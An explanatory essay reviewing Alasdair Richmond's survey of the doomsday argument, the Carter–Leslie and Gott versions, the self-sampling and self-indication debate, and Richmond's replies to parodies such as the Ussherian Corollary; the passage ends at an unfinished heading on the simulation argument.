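# Alasdair Richmond's survey of the doomsday argument, and the debate it reviews

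## The survey and the two versions of the argument

The doomsday argument uses probability to reason about how long humanity will last. It starts from the fact that some 60 billion people were born before the person doing the reasoning, and concludes that this person should raise their probability that humanity will die out fairly soon. Its premises don't mention asteroids, viruses or weapons. The philosopher Alasdair Richmond surveyed the debate in "Recent Work: The Doomsday Argument", a 2006 article in the journal *Philosophical Books* (volume 47, pages 129 to 142).

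Richmond joined the philosophy department at Edinburgh in September 2003, the year the same journal published his "Recent Work: Time Travel". His staff page, the University of Edinburgh's *Alasdair Richmond*, lists both surveys. In a footnote to *Doomsday, Bishop Ussher and simulated worlds*, Richmond (2008) described the doomsday survey as covering the argument, "its forerunners and relatives". Northcott's *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument* refers readers who want an overview to Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* and to Richmond's article. The survey's own text was not consulted here, so what follows draws on Richmond's other writing and the works in the debate, and attributes no argument or verdict to the survey.

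### Where the argument came from

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter first presented the argument in a public lecture in 1983. He had earlier coined the term "anthropic principle" for the warning that observers find themselves only where and when observers can exist, so what they see is a biased sample of what there is. Anthropic reasoning is reasoning that allows for this bias. In the printed version of the lecture, *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, Carter (1983) explained the general idea with the example of a barn that is losing wheat. Either mice or rats are mainly to blame, and the first animal caught in the trap is a mouse. This is not good evidence against the rats, because the trap is a mousetrap and would hardly ever catch a rat. On Carter's view, our own existence similarly limits what we can observe, and we have to correct for that limit.

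The printed lecture is about the evolution of life and contains almost nothing about doomsday. In the discussion afterwards, Carter remarked that a "man made ecological disaster" might well be a subject for the anthropic principle, though it had no direct bearing on that day's talk. So the argument spread by word of mouth. The philosopher John Leslie, its most prolific defender, built his version "working only from rumours", as he put it in a remark quoted in *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* Bostrom (2002), in the chapter *The Doomsday Argument*, traces the rumours to the physicist Frank Tipler and credits Leslie with the first clear statement in print, in 1989. The Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott found a version independently and published it in *Nature* in 1993.

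### An urn with ten names or a thousand

Leslie's version runs on Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The *prior* is the probability you give a hypothesis before the evidence comes in. The *likelihood* is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The *posterior* is the probability you give the hypothesis once you have taken the evidence into account. To get the posterior, multiply the prior by the likelihood, do the same for every rival hypothesis, and divide by the sum of the results. With two hypotheses, H1 and H2, and evidence E:

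P(H1 given E) = P(E given H1) × P(H1) / [P(E given H1) × P(H1) + P(E given H2) × P(H2)]

Richmond illustrates the rule with an example adapted from Leslie. An urn contains slips of paper with names on them, and one of the names is yours. The urn holds either ten names (H1) or a thousand (H2), and your prior probabilities are 0.05 for H1 and 0.95 for H2. Someone draws the slips one at a time without putting them back, and yours comes out third.

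If the urn holds ten names, yours had one chance in ten of coming third. If it holds a thousand, the chance was one in a thousand. The posterior for the small urn is therefore

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.95) = 0.005 / 0.00595 ≈ 0.84

The odds on the small urn have moved from 19 to 1 against to better than 5 to 1 in favour. Any place from first to tenth would have given the same result as third, because the two likelihoods would still be 1/10 and 1/1000. Eleventh place would have ruled out the small urn. The size of the shift depends on the ratio between the two totals. The large urn holds a hundred times as many names, so a place in the first ten multiplies the odds on the small urn by a hundred.

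### From slips of paper to human births

In the Carter–Leslie argument, the slips in the urn stand for all the people who will ever live. Your place in the draw stands for your birth rank, which is your position among all human births. For people now alive, this is about 60 billion, according to the papers in this debate. The small urn represents a future in which humanity soon dies out, and the large one a future in which it survives for a very long time. If six trillion people live in all, a rank of 60 billion puts you in roughly the first 1 per cent. If humanity ends tomorrow, your rank is unsurprising, because almost everyone who ever lived was born before you.

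Bostrom does the calculation with totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion people, keeping Richmond's priors of 5 and 95 per cent. The totals now differ by a factor of a thousand, and the probability of the smaller one rises from 5 to about 98 per cent.

Somebody drew the slips from the urn, but nobody drew us from the human race, so the argument needs the self-sampling assumption (SSA). This is the assumption that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all actual observers, past, present and future, in your reference class, which the standard argument takes to be all humans. Given SSA, your chance of having any particular birth rank is one divided by the total number of humans, exactly as with the slips. The argument depends on this step, because everything else in the calculation is either an estimate of the prior or arithmetic. Many critics accept SSA but add a second principle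 with the opposite effect, the self-indication assumption (SIA), on which your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers in them.

Two hypotheses make for a tidy example, but the real total could be any number. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, wrote out the general case. Let N be the total number of humans and P(N) your prior for each value of it. Learning your rank does two things:

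- It eliminates every total smaller than your rank, since at least that many people have already been born.
- It divides the prior for every remaining total by N, since a random human has a one-in-N chance of holding your rank.

Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one gives the posterior. Nobody disputes the first effect, which only removes impossible cases. The doomsday argument depends on the second effect, which always favours smaller totals over larger ones.

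The argument still needs values for P(N). According to Richmond, defenders usually apply the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour one over another. They fix a largest conceivable total and treat every number up to it as equally probable. Suppose the ceiling is six trillion. Once we rule out totals below 60 billion, the midpoint of our expectations is about three trillion people. Dividing each probability by N lowers that midpoint to 600 billion. Bostrom instead reads Leslie as basing his priors on evidence about actual dangers and discussing those dangers at length. The division by N is the same on either reading, but the resulting probabilities can be very different.

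### A shift without a date

Leslie stressed that the argument is not a prophecy. It gives no year, and it makes early extinction probable only if the prior was high enough to begin with. If the prior for ten names in the urn example is one in a thousand instead of one in twenty, the same third-place draw raises the probability of ten names to about 9 per cent. That is a large increase, but a thousand names is still the better bet.

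Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, reported that he had first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent, and raised it to 40 per cent after considering the doomsday argument. That multiplies the odds by roughly thirteen, compared with a hundred in the urn example. As Northcott notes, Leslie holds that the argument is weaker if the universe is indeterministic, though he thinks it would still justify some shift. He also thought that people could act on the result. If the risks are greater than we supposed, the sensible response is to reduce them, and the improved prospects then lower the prior probability of extinction.

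The size of the shift also depends on how the hypotheses are framed. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* offers a reconstruction closer to Carter's published principles, in which the competing hypotheses are theories about how often species like ours die early. Suppose that such species last for either 200 billion or 200 trillion births, and that the share dying early is equally likely to be anything from none to all. Your credence in our own early extinction then starts at one half. If you learn that you are among the first 200 billion members of your species, the usual urn calculation would raise that to 99.9 per cent. The reconstruction raises it to about 86 per cent, because your early rank is evidence first about the share, and only through the share about us. Other starting distributions give figures between 66 and 97 per cent. Credence in early extinction rises under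 all of them, but the near-certainty of the simple version depends heavily on its simplified hypotheses.

The end doesn't have to be violent, either. Carter (2004), in *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, stated the conclusion in terms of numbers of people. He argued that because we are unlikely to have been born exceptionally early, the people still to come are unlikely to greatly outnumber those who have already lived. Either a catastrophe or a long, gentle fall in population would satisfy that conclusion. Carter (2007), in *Objective and subjective time in anthropic reasoning*, thought such a fall had already begun in some developed countries. He added that environmental considerations support the same conclusion so strongly that the anthropic argument is almost redundant.

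### Gott's interval

Gott's version starts from what he called the Copernican principle, the idea that your location is not special, and applies it to time. If you come across something that has a beginning and an end, and nothing singles out the moment at which you come across it, then you are at a random point in its lifetime. This version doesn't use an urn and, at first sight, doesn't need a prior.

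Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, sets out the derivation. There is a 95 per cent chance that you are somewhere in the middle 95 per cent of the lifetime, outside the first 2.5 per cent and the last 2.5 per cent. Now 2.5 per cent is one fortieth. If you are right at the start of that middle stretch, one fortieth of the lifetime is past and thirty-nine fortieths are to come, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. If you are right at its end, the proportions are reversed and the future is 1/39 of the past. Hence, with 95 per cent confidence:

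past / 39 < future < 39 × past

The factor of 39 comes only from the choice of a 95 per cent interval. A 50 per cent interval assumes you are in the middle half, between one quarter and three quarters of the way through, so the future lasts between a third as long as the past and three times as long. Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was about eight years old. The 50 per cent rule would have given it between three and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years after his visit.

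*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old. Dividing and multiplying that age by 39 gives a future of between 5,100 and 7.8 million years. Gott found this range sobering because it is similar to how long other species have lasted. Mammal species last two million years on average, and he calculated that if we treated ourselves as a random one, we should expect to last between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years.

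Gott also tested his rule on the 313 heads of state and government who were in office on the day his 1993 paper appeared. By 2003 all but one of the cases had been settled, assuming that nobody would still be in office past the age of 100. The interval had been right for 295 leaders and wrong for 17, a success rate of 94.55 per cent. This is good evidence that the rule is right about 95 per cent of the time across a mixed batch of cases, but weaker evidence about any single case where one knows more. Bill Clinton, for example, had been president for 127 days, so the rule predicted that he would serve between three and 4,953 more. Gott narrowed this to between 226 and 2,796 days by taking account of election rules and the fates of earlier presidents, and Clinton served 2,795 more. Gott accepts that such records give tighter estimates, but he applies the bare rule to humanity because we have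 no comparable records for other intelligent species. Bostrom replies that we still know plenty that bears on our survival, and he rejects Gott's version of the argument for leaving it out.

The main difference between the versions is that Leslie starts with a prior and shifts it, so two people who disagree about nuclear war will still disagree afterwards, while Gott's rule gives everyone the same interval. Gott later supplied a prior, using a puzzle from the statistician Harold Jeffreys in which a traveller arrives in an unfamiliar town, sees a tram numbered 100, and has to estimate how many trams the town has. Jeffreys gave each possible number n a prior proportional to 1/n, a "vague" prior meant for someone who knows only that the number is positive. The likelihood of seeing tram 100 is also 1/n, provided there are at least 100 trams. The posterior is therefore proportional to 1/n², and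 the chance that the town has N trams or more is 100/N. The chance of 200 or more is 50 per cent, the same as if we assumed that the traveller was equally likely to see a tram from either half of the fleet. When the same prior is applied to people instead of trams, Leslie's procedure gives Gott's interval.

So Gott's rule does have a prior, one that uses no facts about the world. Kopf and colleagues doubted that it follows from the assumption that you are a random observer, which was all Gott had originally claimed to need. They also noted the awkward result that the expected number of humans is infinite, even though small totals are the most probable.

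The other difference is that Gott's headline figures for our species count years, while Leslie counts births. Because the population has grown so much, the two scales give very different results. Bostrom put the 60 billion births so far into Gott's formula and got between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion births to come. Converting those to years requires a guess about future population. With 12 billion people living 80 years each, there would be 150 million births a year, and at that rate all the births so far would have taken only 400 years. The 95 per cent interval then runs from about ten years to about 15,600, compared with 5,100 to 7.8 million when counting in years. If the population fell steeply, or people lived far longer, the same number of births could stretch over millions of years. Gott switched to counting people when he considered space travel. Colonising the galaxy would mean at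 least a billion times more future humans than have lived so far, and he put the chance of our doing it at about one in a billion.

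## The main objections and the replies to them

Critics of the doomsday argument seldom dispute its arithmetic, but they do question its assumptions about which people you should count yourself among, whether your own existence is evidence, and where the prior probabilities come from.

### Who counts as one of us

SSA does not specify who belongs in your reference class. In *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking* (1999), Bostrom considered classes ranging from all conscious beings to the few people who have heard of the doomsday argument. He called the problem "still unsolved" and thought it was a serious one for the argument's defenders.

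The physicist Ken Olum, in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000), gives an example in which the probability of an event depends on the choice of reference class. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten humans, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. On tails he creates the same ten humans and puts 990 chimpanzees in rooms 11 to 1,000. You are a human in one of the first ten rooms. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, you had only one chance in a hundred of being in those rooms on tails, so the probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 0.99. If they don't belong, you were bound to be there either way, and the probability stays at 1/2. The probability you assign to heads therefore depends on your view of chimpanzees' minds, even though you already know you are human.

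Leslie thought that the choice of reference class perhaps doesn't matter very much. He said the argument could still give us reason to worry about the next few centuries, which will be crowded if we avoid disaster and which come too soon for machines that people would call human. Bostrom answered in *The Doomsday Argument* that many researchers expected machines with human-level thought before 2050. Leslie also replied that you may choose the class to suit your question. Someone counting the red balls in an urn has to decide where red ends and orange begins, and any boundary will do if they keep to it. Similarly, you can count three-armed descendants as human or leave them out, depending on whose survival interests you.

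Bostrom used extreme choices of reference class to show that this freedom causes problems. If your class is everyone born on your birthday or later, you are among its first members and should expect the end almost at once. Leslie, crediting the idea to Carter, replied that the prior probability of humanity ending in the week of your birth is so small that it stays small even after the shift. Bostrom then proposed the class of people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA. Suppose that this group will die out exactly when humanity does, and that your prior for this happening before 2100 is 25 per cent. Suppose also, using invented totals, that early extinction means 100 billion humans, five billion of whom know about Crick and Watson, while late extinction means a trillion humans, 500 billion of whom know. If your class is all humans, the odds on early extinction rise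 tenfold, to a probability of 77 per cent. If it is only those who know about Crick and Watson, the odds rise a hundredfold, to a probability of 97 per cent. Bostrom's objection is stronger than the reply, because both calculations concern the same event and start from the same prior, so adjusting the prior can't reconcile them.

A recent attempt to dissolve the problem comes from Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. They hold that the choice makes no difference to substantive conclusions as long as the class is at least as large as the group you are asking about. That rules out the DNA class for a question about humanity. For wider classes they use a factorisation. Let S be the total number of *Homo sapiens* and H the total for the whole genus *Homo*. Your chance of being any particular member of the genus is

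1/H = (S/H) × (1/S)

so the doomsday factor 1/S is still there, multiplied by the fraction of the genus that belongs to our species.

This works if your beliefs about the fraction are independent of your beliefs about S. In Olum's example they aren't, because one coin fixes both, so it still matters whether chimpanzees count. The choice of class would also matter if a wider class had about the same total whether or not humans died out early, because there would then be hardly any shift.

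### Does existing count as evidence?

In 1992 the philosopher Dennis Dieks objected that Carter's argument overlooks your chance of existing at all. If humanity lasts a very long time, far more people will live to wonder about their place in history, so you are more likely to be one of them. *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, by Bostrom and Ćirković, traces the idea from Dieks, who did not put it very clearly, to Kopf and colleagues, who showed in 1994 that this effect exactly cancels the one Carter described. Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock reached the same result in 1999. Olum's paper, published in a journal in 2002, also answered objections to the self-indication assumption itself.

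The principle is SIA, and the cancellation takes one line. SIA multiplies the prior for each total by N, because a population of N offers N chances to be you. Your birth rank then divides it by N:

P(N) × N × (1/N) = P(N)

Your birth rank still rules out any total number of humans smaller than itself, but the remaining totals return to their original relative probabilities. The table applies this to Bostrom's totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion, with weights measured relative to the smaller total.

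| Calculation | Weight on 200 billion | Weight on 200 trillion | Probability of 200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5% |
| Birth rank under SSA, without SIA | 0.05 | 0.00095 | about 98% |
| SIA, before birth rank | 0.05 | 950 | about 0.005% |
| SIA, then birth rank | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5% |

Olum argues for SIA on grounds other than its convenience here. He considers a coin toss that creates ten people on heads and a thousand on tails, and compares two versions that use people who already exist. In the first, the experimenter picks subjects at random from a huge pool. Being picked is then a hundred times likelier on tails, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms brings the odds back to even. In the second, the experimenter has promised you a place however the coin lands, so being picked is no evidence about the toss, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms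 strongly favours heads.

Leslie's reasoning works if the experimenter promised you a place however the coin landed. But the experimenter can promise places to at most ten people, because heads requires only ten. If the coin lands tails, the other 990 participants must have started with different information from yours. Olum thinks our case is like being picked at random from a pool, because nobody guaranteed that we would exist.

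Leslie raised a problem for the self-indication assumption (SIA). L. S. Marochnik proposed that planets form only in a narrow band of our galaxy. The Sun lies in that band, which seems to support the proposal. Under SIA, however, a rival theory with planets everywhere starts with an advantage because it has more observers, and the Sun's location only cancels that advantage. Olum accepted this result and admitted that it was counterintuitive.

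Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates that seem equally plausible. One implies a trillion trillion observers in the universe and the other a trillion trillion trillion. Before the physicists can run a simple experiment to decide between the theories, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second has a trillion times as many observers and is therefore a trillion times more likely. The doomsday shift can't cancel this, because applying it would require knowing your position among all observers in the cosmos, which nobody knows. Bostrom and Ćirković regard the result as close to a refutation of SIA.

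Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the priors are equal, but suggests they might not be. Perhaps a theory should lose prior probability in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, just as you trust a stranger's promise less the more money he offers in return for your dollar. Bostrom and Ćirković reply that cosmologists show no such preference for small universes, and that Occam's razor favors theories with fewer assumptions, not less matter. They also change the story so that the two universes are the same size but one is more densely populated, which makes a penalty on size irrelevant. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars against one thousand on the crowded theory, and loses when an experiment goes against it. The experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of misleading, which is too small to outweigh trillion-to-one odds in the theory's favor, so he bets on it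 again.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) points out that SIA favours a universe crowded with civilisations, while searches have found no others. This may count against SIA, but it doesn't refute it, because the searches have covered very little of what could be searched. SIA's supporters would have to suppose that something keeps the number of observers down.

### What it costs to reject self-indication

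Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, argues that avoiding the presumptuous philosopher leads to a worse result. In the paper's example, a nuclear device will destroy the world only if a random number generator, choosing between 1 and 50, picks 47. Otherwise humanity can expect a long future, which would make the total number of humans a thousand times larger. The chance of 47 is 2 per cent, but someone who applies SSA without SIA must put it at about 95 per cent before the generator has run.

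Bostrom gives a stranger example. Adam and Eve are the only people alive, and they know that having a child would lead to billions of descendants. They firmly resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. If the deer doesn't come, they will have been the first two of billions of people, which is extremely improbable under SSA, so Adam can confidently expect the deer to come.

Adelstein argues that only SIA avoids such results. An early birth rank always favours small totals, and only an equally strong reason to favour large ones can offset it. Excluding future people from the reference class does not help. Suppose Adam has no idea who or when he is, and thinks it equally likely that the first human has no descendants or that the first human's line brings the total to ten billion. A voice then tells him that he is the first human. This was certain on the first hypothesis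 and had a one in ten billion chance on the second. If he refuses to update towards the smaller total, he is treating evidence unfairly, because learning that he was born later would have proved the larger one.

This partly answers a difficulty Bostrom found in the doomsday argument. To make a sceptic accept the shift, a defender has to describe a situation in which the sceptic doesn't know their birth rank but otherwise knows what they know now. Bostrom could not find a convincing one. Adelstein's Adam is in such a situation, though it is harder to imagine forgetting our own place in history while still knowing about nuclear weapons.

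Bostrom accepted Adam's confidence that the deer would turn up, arguing that good probabilistic reasoning will mislead some people in unusual circumstances. Adelstein replies that this confidence is unreasonable whether or not the deer appears, because the probability of a future event shouldn't depend on its consequences.

SIA has a similar effect on the past, as Adelstein concedes. Suppose the universe would have become infinite only if the players in a poker game a century ago drew a long run of royal flushes. SIA implies that you should now believe they drew them. Adelstein finds this tolerable, since we often believe in improbable past events because of the traces they left, and your existence would be such a trace. Rejecting SIA also has presumptuous consequences. If archaeologists found good evidence for quadrillions of prehistoric people just like us, a philosopher using SSA would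 have to tell them they were probably wrong, because we would then be improbably late in human history. However, Adelstein's own view supports the belief that every possible person exists, which is a very strong conclusion to draw from your existence alone.

Brewer and colleagues take the opposite view. They multiply the probability that someone exactly like you exists by the probability that you are that person rather than another observer. If they used only the first probability, with a prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude, you would be 99.9 per cent sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand habitable planets. When they include the second, the number of observers cancels out, so the presumptuous philosopher's argument fails and your existence supports only theories on which at least one observer was likely.

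The doomsday factor remains, though. A full description of you includes your birth rank, so you could appear in only one place in human history, however long that history is, and the selection step still divides by N. Brewer and colleagues accept the odd results that follow. For example, a woman who learned that she was the last human alive would have some reason to lower her estimate of how many people had ever lived. They compare this to ordinary statistics, where an unlucky sample can mislead anyone. Bostrom gives essentially the same answer about Adam, and Adelstein's objection applies equally here.

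### Where the prior comes from

Someone who rejects SIA still needs a prior. Dieks (2001) concluded that the argument is "formally valid, but ineffective", because it relates priors to posteriors without fixing either. Dieks (2005), in *Reasoning About the Future*, added that our ordinary estimates already reflect our place in history. For example, an analyst who estimates the risk of nuclear war knows what century it is. If such estimates are posteriors, it is a mistake to apply the shift to them again. In an annotated bibliography also called *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom objected that this reply works only if the priors behind those estimates already favour large populations, which amounts to assuming SIA.

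The vague 1/N prior that Gott adopted gives every factor of ten an equal share and uses no information about dangers. Applied to births, it makes the posterior proportional to 1/N², as it did for trams, so the chance that the total exceeds k times the births so far is 1/k. With 60 billion births so far, there is a 95 per cent chance that the final total stays under twenty times that number, or 1.2 trillion. The blog post *Against the Copernicans* (2007) quotes a general formula for the same posterior, in which the chance that the future lasts between a and b times as long as the past is 1/(a + 1) − 1/(b + 1). Setting a to 0 and b to 19 gives 95 per cent. Gott's interval also gives 95 per cent, but it cuts off 2.5 per cent at each end instead of 5 per cent at the top.

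This prior needs an upper limit on lifetimes, or its probabilities can't add up to one. Gott had suggested a limit of 1 followed by five million zeros, in years. Olum tested the prior with this limit on the Berlin Wall. Anyone using it on the day the Wall went up would have given the Wall a one-in-a-million chance of lasting between one and 100,000 years, which nobody would have believed.

Bostrom objects that Gott leaves out what we already know, and gives the example of a plot to blow up Stonehenge. A plotter whose explosives are already in the truck shouldn't expect Stonehenge to last another century because it has stood for nearly four thousand years. Bostrom also objects, and Olum stresses, that Gott fails to account for the fact that longer-lasting things are more likely to be there when you happen to look. Correcting for this multiplies the prior by the lifetime T and cancels Gott's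 factor of 1/T, so a thing's age only rules out lifetimes shorter than that. Olum's clearest example is a radioactive nucleus, whose age has no bearing on how much longer it will last. This is the same cancellation as with SIA, in a case where the answer is known from physics.

Gott's rule still has some value. Caves (2008) would restrict it to phenomena with no identifiable time scale. Kierland and Monton (2005), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, find faults in the details but defend the central insight that, in many circumstances, the older a process is, the longer it will probably continue. Broadway shows seem to fit this pattern. Olum collected the runs of shows that opened between 1970 and 1990 and found that most closed fairly early, after which the numbers fell off roughly as Gott's rule requires. This helps explain Gott's successes with long-running shows. For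 very new shows, the rule overestimated the chance of an early closing. In one case it gave a 97.5 per cent chance of closing within 156 days, compared with 78 per cent in the data.

The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks data should decide the matter in every case. In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, he notes that Gott's 95 per cent interval is so wide that an outcome within it offers little support for his method. Gott's assumption also implies, more specifically, that of repressive regimes that have lasted 50 years, as the Soviet Union had by about 1969, one in forty should fall within 1.3 years and one in forty should last another 1,950. Sober doubts the second figure in particular. For biological groups, he cites Leigh Van Valen's evidence that the risk of extinction for a genus or family doesn't depend on its age, whereas Gott's rule implies that older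 ones will last longer.

Sober argues against Leslie that urn models are appropriate only where there is a chance process to model, and that no process assigned us our birth dates. He also proposes a test of the assumption that your place in time is a random sample. If it is, then among equally old organisations that still exist, the ones you joined earliest should tend to close first. Sober joined a coin collectors' association as a child and the American Philosophical Association much later, and he sees no reason to expect the coin collectors' association to close sooner.

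The test is weaker than it seems because Bostrom had already argued that the doomsday shift disappears when there are many observers outside the group in question, as there are with a coin collectors' association. Bostrom and Ćirković answer the objection about the missing process by saying that "random sample" is only shorthand for a way of assigning probabilities. You can give each of three closed doors a one-third chance of hiding a prize without believing that anyone rolled a die. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that rationality doesn't require you to assign any particular probabilities to being one observer instead of another, so you don't have to accept either SSA or SIA.

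The mathematician Randall McCutcheon argues that the most extreme results come from extreme priors. In his reconstruction, *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, the shift depends on your prior for the share of species like ours that die early. If you are sure that either all or none of them do, and think the two equally likely, an early birth rank raises the probability of early extinction from 50 to 99.9 per cent, as in the urn. If you are sure that exactly half of them do, the same rank leaves the probability at 50 per cent, as it would under SIA. Bostrom had got the second result from SSA alone, by imagining a million short-lived civilisations and a million long-lived ones. McCutcheon prefers the results in between, because few people could claim to be certain of either picture.

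McCutcheon's reading of Carter also avoids both the presumptuous philosopher and Adam's deer. On this reading, the size of the population matters when you compare outcomes of a process whose chances you know, but not when you compare theories about what those chances are. The probability that a deer appears is then the ordinary one, and the physicists still need to run their experiment. Leslie came close to this view, admitting that if God decides how many people to create by throwing dice that you know to be fair, your own position gives you no reason to change the odds. But McCutcheon's reading requires a sharp distinction between events and theories, which Olum refuses to draw.

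Evidence could resolve some of these disagreements. Better estimates of the dangers we face would change the priors, and records of how long things last can show where Gott's rule is reliable. Knowing what share of civilisations end early would matter even more, since on both Bostrom's and McCutcheon's accounts our birth rank adds nothing once that share is well established. But such evidence won't settle which reference class to use or whether to favour theories with more observers. Those are disagreements about how to turn evidence into probabilities, and each side has mostly argued by inventing cases in which the other's rule looks absurd. Sober would not accept this division between two kinds of disagreement, because he takes even the sampling assumption to be a claim about the world that observation can refute.

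## Richmond's own position

Richmond has defended the doomsday argument against objections he thinks are bad, but he doesn't endorse it. He gives his views mainly in two papers in the journal *Ratio*, from 2008 and 2017, and in an interview from 2016 or later. Much of the 2008 paper, *Doomsday, Bishop Ussher and simulated worlds*, concerns a parody of the argument, and his answer to the parody shows what he thinks the argument can and can't do.

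### A short past as well as a short future

The parody comes from Timothy Chambers's *Do Doomsday's Proponents Think We Were Born Yesterday?* (2001). He called it the Ussherian Corollary, after the bishop who dated the Creation to 4004 BC. The doomsday argument favours a short future because that makes our place in history more probable, but a short past would do the same. Suppose 60 billion people lived before us, six billion are alive now and 34 billion are still to come. A random human has a 6 per cent chance of being alive now. Removing 30 billion people from either the future or the past raises that chance to 8.6 per cent. Chambers concluded that anyone who can't accept a recent creation should reject the doomsday argument too.

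Richmond tried several replies that he considered peripheral, including two that leave the parallel between past and future intact. The first was that the Corollary should go further, since the shortest past makes our position most likely. We should then believe that the world began five minutes ago with six billion people already in place. The second was that a young Earth would make an early end more likely. If Adam and Eve had six billion descendants in about 6,000 years, the population has grown very steeply, and if that growth continued, our birth ranks would soon look unusually early.

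His main reply is that we know roughly how many people have lived from archaeology and radiocarbon dating, but have no such data for the future. Richmond also compares the doomsday argument to a lever, because it only scales the probabilities we bring to it. If we give a recent creation a probability of one in a billion, and it would make the total number of humans ten times smaller, the argument raises that probability to about one in 100 million, which is still negligible. The usual 5 per cent prior for early extinction is large enough for a shift to matter.

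Chambers had anticipated the appeal to dating methods. He suggested that cosmology might one day rule out an early end, which would put past and future on the same footing again. Richmond presumed Chambers meant something like the Final Anthropic Principle, a speculative claim that intelligent life, once it appears in the universe, never dies out. But even if that is true, the surviving intelligent life needn't be human. Richmond wrote that we would need "census-returns from the future" to match our knowledge of the past.

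This reply shows that supporters of the doomsday argument don't have to believe in a young Earth. It is a weaker answer to Chambers' underlying objection, which was to Leslie's assumption that being born is enough like having your name drawn from an urn. If that assumption is right, we have some reason to favour a short past, even though the evidence for a long one overwhelms it. That reason matters more when the evidence is less secure, as in Adelstein's example of the archaeologists and the quadrillions of prehistoric people.

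A well-founded prior also does not guarantee a reasonable result. In Adelstein's example of the nuclear device, the prior is a known chance, yet the shift still turns an unlikely disaster into a very likely one. Pointing out that the argument only scales probabilities will do little to reassure someone who finds that absurd.

### Damned in the Sun

Richmond offered a parody of his own to show what goes wrong when we discard evidence to make our position probable. In 1714 Tobias Swinden argued that Hell is in the Sun, which is hot enough and has room for the hundred thousand million or more souls he expected it to hold. Richmond set 100 billion damned souls against the six billion people then living on Earth, and left out the saved. If you are a random soul and don't know which group you belong to, then

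P(damned) = 100 billion / (100 billion + 6 billion) ≈ 0.94

A determined "Solarian" can explain away the objection that life on Earth doesn't feel like Hell by supposing that the damned only gradually realise where they are, and that damnation is bearable until they do. Philip Gosse used a similar device in 1857 to reconcile creation with the signs of an older world, arguing that the trees in Eden would have had growth rings.

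Richmond objects that the Solarian argument undermines itself. If we are in Hell, many of our ordinary beliefs are false, including the belief that people die and leave this world. But the calculation works only if our beliefs about the sizes of the two populations are true, and we have no good reason to keep those while giving up the rest. A young Earth raises the same problem, since it requires scribes to have preserved a true history while all the physical evidence of an ancient world is misleading. Richmond concludes that, besides checking whether a hypothesis is consistent with experience, we should ask how much of our other knowledge we would lose by accepting it.

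The doomsday argument passes this test more easily than its parodies. Its birth ranks come from ordinary estimates of past population, and an early extinction wouldn't make those estimates wrong.

### Monton's version without birth ranks

If birth ranks protect the argument from Chambers's objection, a version without them should be vulnerable to it. Monton (2002) had constructed such a version in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank* to defend SIA. Monton agreed with Bostrom that the Presumptuous Philosopher, who applies SIA without knowing a birth rank, was unreasonable, but argued that the doomsday shift doesn't require knowing a birth rank.

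In place of a rank, Monton used a property he knew he had, which was being alone at a particular address in Lexington, Kentucky, during one particular minute in April 2002. He compared totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion humans, with priors of 5 and 95 per cent, and assumed that both hypotheses gave the same number of people on Earth during that minute. The calculation then has two steps:

- Learning that *someone* was alone there at that time favours neither hypothesis, because both make it equally probable.
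- Learning that *you* were that person favours the smaller total. Under SSA the probability is one in 200 billion if the smaller total is right, and one in 200 trillion if the larger one is.

The probability of the smaller total rises to 98 per cent, the same as with a birth rank. Monton concluded that the Presumptuous Philosopher could also apply the shift, provided the two cosmic theories agree on the number of observers in some suitable region of space and time. SIA and the shift would then cancel out, and the physicists would still need to do their experiment.

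Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, replied that Monton's argument relies on implicit knowledge of birth rank. As Richmond explains the objection, Monton has to choose a property that someone would have even if the smaller total is correct. Otherwise, learning that someone has it would already favour the larger total, as learning that there had been a 500th US president would. But if the property must belong to someone in the smaller population, knowing you have it tells you that you are among the first 200 billion people, which is an approximate birth rank.

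Richmond also objected that Monton's argument either depends on birth ranks after all or supports a recent beginning for humanity, the conclusion called the Ussherian Corollary. If Monton could find a property that reveals nothing about rank, we could use it to compare two hypotheses that agree about how many people are alive now but disagree about how many lived before. You are more likely to be the person with the property if few people lived before, so having it would favor a recent beginning. Monton can't use archaeology to rule this out, because a count of past humans would reveal his approximate rank. Monton did specify that his hypotheses agree about the population up to now, but Richmond replied that the evidence didn't require this stipulation.

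Monton may have a way out, however. He wanted the shift only in combination with SIA, which favours a large past population by the same factor as the shift favours a small one. The two therefore cancel for the past, as they do for the future. Richmond's dilemma is a greater threat to someone who accepts Monton's shift but rejects SIA.

### The Simulation Argument

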